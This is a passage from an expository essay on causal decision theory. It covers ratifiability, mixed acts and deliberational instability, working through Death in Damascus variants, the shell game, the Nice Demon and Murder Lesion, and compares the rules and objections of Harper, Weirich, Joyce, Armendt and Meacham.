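The value is the same for both predictors because in each case you end up with expectations about the forecast that make your options equally good. But a predictor's motives can affect which mixture you need. If the demon wanted you to lose as much as possible, it would gain more from correctly predicting the second act than the first, so you would have to choose the first with probability 2/3 to leave the demon indifferent.

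### Harper's variant with 5 added

Harper says that half and half is still the solution when staying is worth 5 more, and that deliberation still gets stuck there. He is right that it solves the game, because half and half is worth −47.5 wherever Death looks, and no other mixed act guarantees as much. But a calculation that is not in Harper's paper shows that the fixed point of deliberation is no longer at half and half.

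Harper describes a man who updates his beliefs about Death to fit his own inclinations, which makes Death a matching predictor. If the man's probability of staying is one half, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is then worth −45 and going −50, so he has a reason to lean further towards staying. In general, if his probability of staying is x, staying is worth 5 − 100x and going is worth −100(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.525, which is both the fixed point and the ratifiable mixed act.

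Two later examples have the same structure. In one of Plommer's problems, a host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects you not to open, and you receive an extra $10 for opening box A. Deliberation stops when your probability of opening box A is 11/20. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a man who must pay $1,000 to flee Damascus and settles on a probability of 50.05% for staying. In each case the more attractive option must have a probability above one half, so that the greater risk of a correct forecast cancels its advantage.

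Tossing the coin passes Harper's test only if the man expects Death to look in Damascus with probability 0.525. A success-seeking Death is willing to use that probability, but he is equally willing to use any other, since he has an even chance of finding the man in either city. The man therefore needs some further reason to expect 0.525. For example, if Death always settled such ties by going to Damascus, riding to Aleppo would be better than tossing the coin, and no option, pure or mixed, would be ratifiable.

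At the end of the 1986 paper, Harper concedes that your beliefs given a mixed act need not be the weighted average of your beliefs given each pure act in it, if you assign utilities to the predictor and expect it to make a best response. His 1993 paper gives an example from Skyrms's own model. One player may comply or defy, the other may attack or back down, and each follows the other's reasoning stage by stage. Between two stages, the probability that the first player will defy rises from 54.5% to 62.4%, and the probability that the other will back down rises from 69.2% to 78.2%. If the second probability were a weighted average of fixed beliefs given each pure act, the probability of backing down given defiance would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Harper suggests that at each stage the player is considering a new mixed act directly.

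Even with this concession, Harper says, neither shell 2 nor shell 3 is a reasonable pure option in the shell game, whatever the predictor's utilities, as long as you remain certain that the predictor would have foreseen your choice.

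## Where the method gives no answer or a doubtful one

Harper's solution to Death in Damascus works only if tossing the coin doesn't reduce the man's payoff. Suppose tossing it reduces his payoff by some amount c above zero. At even odds, each city is worth −50 and the coin toss is worth −50 − c, so he would do better to go straight to either city. Uneven odds don't help, because a mixed act is worth the weighted average of its pure options minus c, which is always less than the better of the two. Neither city is ratifiable either, so any such reduction leaves the man with no ratifiable option.

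A fee can also bring back a bad answer. In the shell game, a charge of one cent makes every mixed act unratifiable, which leaves Shell 1 as the only ratifiable option. Harper's rule then selects Shell 1, worth ten cents, over a mixed act worth about $73. The test also ignores how badly an option fails. If the coin in Damascus costs 1, tossing it falls short of the best alternative by 1 and choosing a city outright falls short by about 100, but both simply count as failing.

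Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern disagrees. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018), he argues that a penalty for randomising is not pathological, because randomising takes mental effort.

Halpern also describes a result that gives Harper some support. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. If players must pay a fee to randomise, however small, the game has no Nash equilibrium. A player who randomises could do better by always playing a single best reply and saving the fee, and if neither randomises, at least one of them would gain by changing moves. Harper can therefore say that his test fails where game theory fails too. But people still play rock-paper-scissors, even in world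 championships, and the man in Damascus still has to choose where to spend the next day.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a fee of this kind to attack causal decision theory itself. In their example, taken from Arif Ahmed, you value your life at $1,000 and can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death predicts perfectly where you will go if you don't buy the coin, but can only guess how it will land, so buying it raises your chance of survival from zero to 50%. Yet whatever you believe about where Death is, the causal expected utility of at least one city is 500 or more, and that of the coin is 499. Causal decision theory therefore tells you to refuse the coin. Harper's rule gives no advice, since no option is ratifiable. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that a causal reasoner never believes he can escape Death, but acts as if his chance of survival were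 at least one half.

Soares and Levinstein propose asking what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different output, assuming Death predicts you by running nearly the same procedure. If your procedure selected Aleppo, Death would be in Aleppo. If it selected the coin, you would have an even chance of avoiding Death, so you should buy the coin. A causal theorist can answer that Death's location is already settled and that buying the coin will not change it. The proposal also needs a theory of what would be true if a mathematical procedure gave an output it does not give, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that no full theory exists.

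### Predictors who respond to randomising

Halpern proves that a ratifiable option always exists if randomising carries no penalty and your beliefs given a mixed act are the weighted average of your beliefs given its pure options, as they are with a matching predictor. The proof resembles Nash's proof for games. For each option, pure or mixed, you find the options that would be best supposing you had chosen it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one option is among its own best replies, which makes it ratifiable.

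Halpern gives an example in which the second condition fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if it expects you to open the blue one, and in the blue box if it expects you to open the red one. With only these rules, opening each with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. But suppose the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it expects you to randomise. If you suppose that you randomise, at any odds, you would do better to open the red box outright, but if you suppose that you do that, you would do better to open the blue one. So no option is ratifiable, even though randomising is free.

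In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Wolfgang Schwarz drops Harper's assumption that Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. Tossing the coin is then worth −100, because Death will be in whichever city it sends the man to. But the man doesn't know which city that is, so supposing that he tosses the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either. Going straight to one of them would then be worth −50, which is better than tossing. The coin toss therefore fails Harper's test, as does going straight to either city.

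Schwarz makes the case harder by supposing that Death always foresees the result of randomising but predicts outright choices correctly only 60% of the time. The man now has a 40% chance of survival if he simply picks a city, and none if he tosses a coin. Neither city is ratifiable, because if he chooses one, he would have had a 60% chance of survival in the other. Schwarz considers several verdicts, including that every option is irrational, that decision theory gives no answer (which is Harper's view), that it is indeterminate what the man may do, and that some backup rule applies. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should simply pick a city, because the objection to either applies equally to the other.

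In another of Schwarz's examples, the man can also go to Homs, where he will be tortured. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen where the man will end up, even if the man randomises. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in the predicted city to do something mildly unpleasant to the man. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus.

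| | Predicts Aleppo | Predicts Damascus | Predicts Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only pure option that passes, because −20 is better than −25. In the shell game, a mixed act let Harper avoid a similar result. Here a coin toss between Aleppo and Damascus is worth −1, while going straight to either would be worth −0.5, so the coin toss fails. If these four options are the only ones, the man who follows Harper's rule is tortured when he could have lost about 1.

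Schwarz is unsure whether to accept this. One could defend going to Homs as causal theorists defend taking both boxes, on the grounds that Dionysos expects a rational man to go there and the gas is already prepared. One could also treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single, less specific option. If the man supposes he will go to one of them and thinks each equally likely, they are worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10. The combined option passes, and he may then choose either city.

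Dmitri Gallow, who defends a related view in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, suggested in a comment on Schwarz's post that the man should consider how much good each choice would do. If he supposes that he goes to Homs, he expects to do 5 better than he would in either other city. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, he expects to do 9 better than he would in Homs. Gallow therefore favours Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, Homs would have an advantage of 10, and Gallow would choose it. Unlike Harper's test, this comparison uses the size of a difference as well as its direction.

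### More than one stable option

Skyrms's Nice Demon rewards you for doing what it predicted:

| | Predicts A | Predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

Both options are ratifiable, so Harper's rule has you compare them by your present beliefs. If you are more than two-thirds confident that the demon predicted A, the rule selects A. You then get 1, although you would have expected 2 if you had chosen B. Randomising doesn't help. The only ratifiable mixed act against a matching predictor chooses A with probability 2/3. It is worth 2/3 whatever you now believe about the forecast, and the better of A and B is always worth at least that much.

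In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich argues that A is the wrong choice here. Harper's rule uses beliefs that are out of date by the time you decide, because your decision tells you something about the forecast. Weirich concedes that A may be plausible for people who need time to think, but he assumes thought is instantaneous. He also rejects Harper's view of cases without a ratifiable option, because he thinks some choices in those cases are still rational and a complete theory should identify them.

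Weirich's own rule has two stages. First, you discard any "opposed" option. An option is opposed if, supposing you choose it, some alternative would be better, and no series of further changes leads from that alternative back to the original option. Each change in the series must be to something at least as good, supposing you had chosen the option before it. Second, you take the remaining option with the highest expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. With an accurate predictor, this is the remaining option that has the highest payoff if predicted.

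In Harper's version of Death in Damascus with 5 added for staying, each city leads back to the other. Weirich thinks that an objection to staying is futile if acting on it would lead you back to where you began, so neither city is opposed. You should stay, because being caught in Damascus is worth 5 more than being caught in Aleppo. The table compares the two rules for an accurate predictor when you cannot randomise:

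| Problem | Harper's rule | Weirich's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus with 5 added | No advice | Stay |
| Richter's partner | No advice | First option |
| Shell game | Shell 1 | Shell 3 |
| Nice Demon | A or B, depending on your beliefs | B |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is opposed because taking both would be better, and someone taking both has no reason to switch back. In the shell game, choosing shell 2 gives a reason to switch to shell 3, and choosing shell 3 gives a reason to switch to shell 2. Shell 3 pays $20 if predicted, while shell 2 pays $10. Weirich proves that every problem with finitely many options has at least one unopposed option, so his rule always gives an answer in such problems.

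The second stage resembles evidential decision theory, and Harper could object to it for that reason. If you are 90% confident that the Nice Demon predicted A, then A is worth 0.9 and B 0.2. You would choose B only because it would be good news about a forecast you cannot change.

Weirich's rule also depends on how far back you go when you suppose a choice. He usually goes back to a time before you were disposed to make that choice, and works forward from there. A predictor bases its forecast on your disposition, so the forecast changes with the option you suppose. In Sobel's popcorn case, however, the cinema has popcorn or lacks it before you form any disposition. You should stay in your seat if you hold that fact fixed, but going for popcorn looks very good if you go back further and let it vary. Weirich admits he has no complete theory of which facts to hold fixed.

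### When choosing to randomise is not evidence

Mixed acts worked against Death because he could foresee that the man would toss a coin. In other problems, such as Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, your act is evidence about something unconnected with a coin toss. Joyce (2009) gives Murder Lesion precise numbers in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

Suppose you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes them miss. The lesion also makes them bolder, so 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Your probability of having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10, or 4.

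Neither option is ratifiable. If you suppose that you shoot, your probability of having the lesion rises to 75%, and shooting is worth −5. If you suppose that you refrain, that probability falls to 12.5%, and shooting would have been worth 7.5.

Suppose you use a chance device that makes you shoot with probability p. If the device is independent of the lesion, and choosing to use it is no evidence about your nerve, your probability of having the lesion stays at 0.3. Shooting is still worth 4 and refraining 0, so the mixed act is worth 4p. This is less than 4 unless p is 1, so every real mixture fails. A mixed act that shot with probability 0.6 would pass if your beliefs given the mixture were the weighted average of your beliefs given shooting and given refraining, as Halpern's second condition requires, but shooting because of a chance device's result is no sign of nerve.

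The problem can arise when choosing to randomise would not change your beliefs about the state you care about. The pure options then keep their present values, and a mixed act can pass only if the options in it are already tied for best.

### Joyce's equilibrium of belief

Egan thinks that causal decision theory tells you to shoot and that shooting is irrational. Joyce replies that the theory tells you how to evaluate your options at each moment, but that you should act on an evaluation only if it meets two conditions. It must use all your relevant evidence, including evidence about your own inclinations. It must also be consistent with your being confident that you will choose an option with the highest expected utility.

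Your first evaluation fails both conditions. It favours shooting, but you began with only a 28% probability that you would shoot. If you expect to act rationally, you should raise that probability, which also raises your probability of having the lesion and makes shooting less attractive. You stop revising only when you think you are as likely to have the lesion as not, and shooting and refraining are then both worth 0.

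The probability of shooting at that point depends on how you treat the evidence from your own inclinations. If you keep fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, you settle on a 60% probability of shooting, but you have to believe that people like you shoot 90% of the time with the lesion and 30% without it. If you instead keep the original figures of 70% and 10%, you settle on 40%. Joyce prefers the second method because the lesion is a partial cause of the act, but he has no decisive argument against the first.

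Once you have reached this equilibrium, Joyce says, you may shoot, refrain or randomise. Its probabilities measure how strongly you are drawn to each option, and you need not act with those frequencies. He compares them with Aumann's interpretation of a mixed strategy, in which the probabilities are the other players' beliefs and nobody needs to toss a coin. Choosing between tied options is picking, and does not express a judgement that one is better.

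This differs from performing a mixed act in Harper's sense, and it drops his requirement that the chosen act be ratifiable. With Joyce's preferred figures, if you suppose at equilibrium that you shoot, your probability of having the lesion rises from 50% to 87.5%. Shooting is then worth −7.5 and refraining 0, so shooting is not ratifiable, but Joyce still counts it as permissible.

### Whether stability matters at all

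In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) thinks that even Joyce requires too much. On his view, causal decision theory endorses whatever has the highest expected utility given your beliefs when you act, whether or not you have reached an equilibrium. Mary, the would-be killer in Egan's story, should shoot if she acts on her initial beliefs. Once she notices that wanting to shoot suggests she has the lesion, she should refrain. Armendt argues that Egan uses Mary's later beliefs to condemn advice based on her initial ones. Egan also stops the deliberation at an arbitrary point, since an inclination to refrain would give Mary a reason to think she could shoot straight.

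Further thought can take a lot of time and effort, and Armendt sees nothing irrational in acting before your beliefs settle. If you recognise that a problem will end in a tie, he suggests just picking an option. He thinks a mixed act, if one is available, is an equally good way to break the tie, but he warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it.

Whether picking a city is as good as tossing a coin depends on what Death can predict. At equilibrium, each city and the coin toss are worth −50 by the man's current beliefs. But if Death predicts picks accurately and cannot predict coins, nearly everyone who picks a city will die, compared with half of those who toss a coin. Of the two options, only the coin toss passes Harper's test.

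Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to defending causal decision theory with mixed acts. People often have no suitable chance device, and the theory would be much less interesting if it applied only to those who had one. Adding a coin also changes the problem. The man in the original story has almost no chance of surviving, while the man with an unpredictable coin has a 50% chance. A good result in the second problem therefore does not excuse a bad result in the first.

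A defender might reply that a theory can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible. Meacham accepts that principle but points out that evidential decision theory avoids instability without mixed acts. He counts instability against causal decision theory, though not necessarily decisively.

He also describes a case in which instability does harm. The man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. After a few steps towards Aleppo, he begins to think that Death is there and turns back, but then he begins to think that Death is in Damascus and turns round again. He wanders for four hours, thirsty and tired, before the threat of the jackals gives him a reason to head for the nearer city. He could have avoided this by binding himself to one city at the start. A free and unpredictable coin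 would also have worked, since its result would give him no evidence of where Death was and so no reason to turn back. But Meacham's objection applies here too, because a man with such a coin has an option that the man in the desert lacks.
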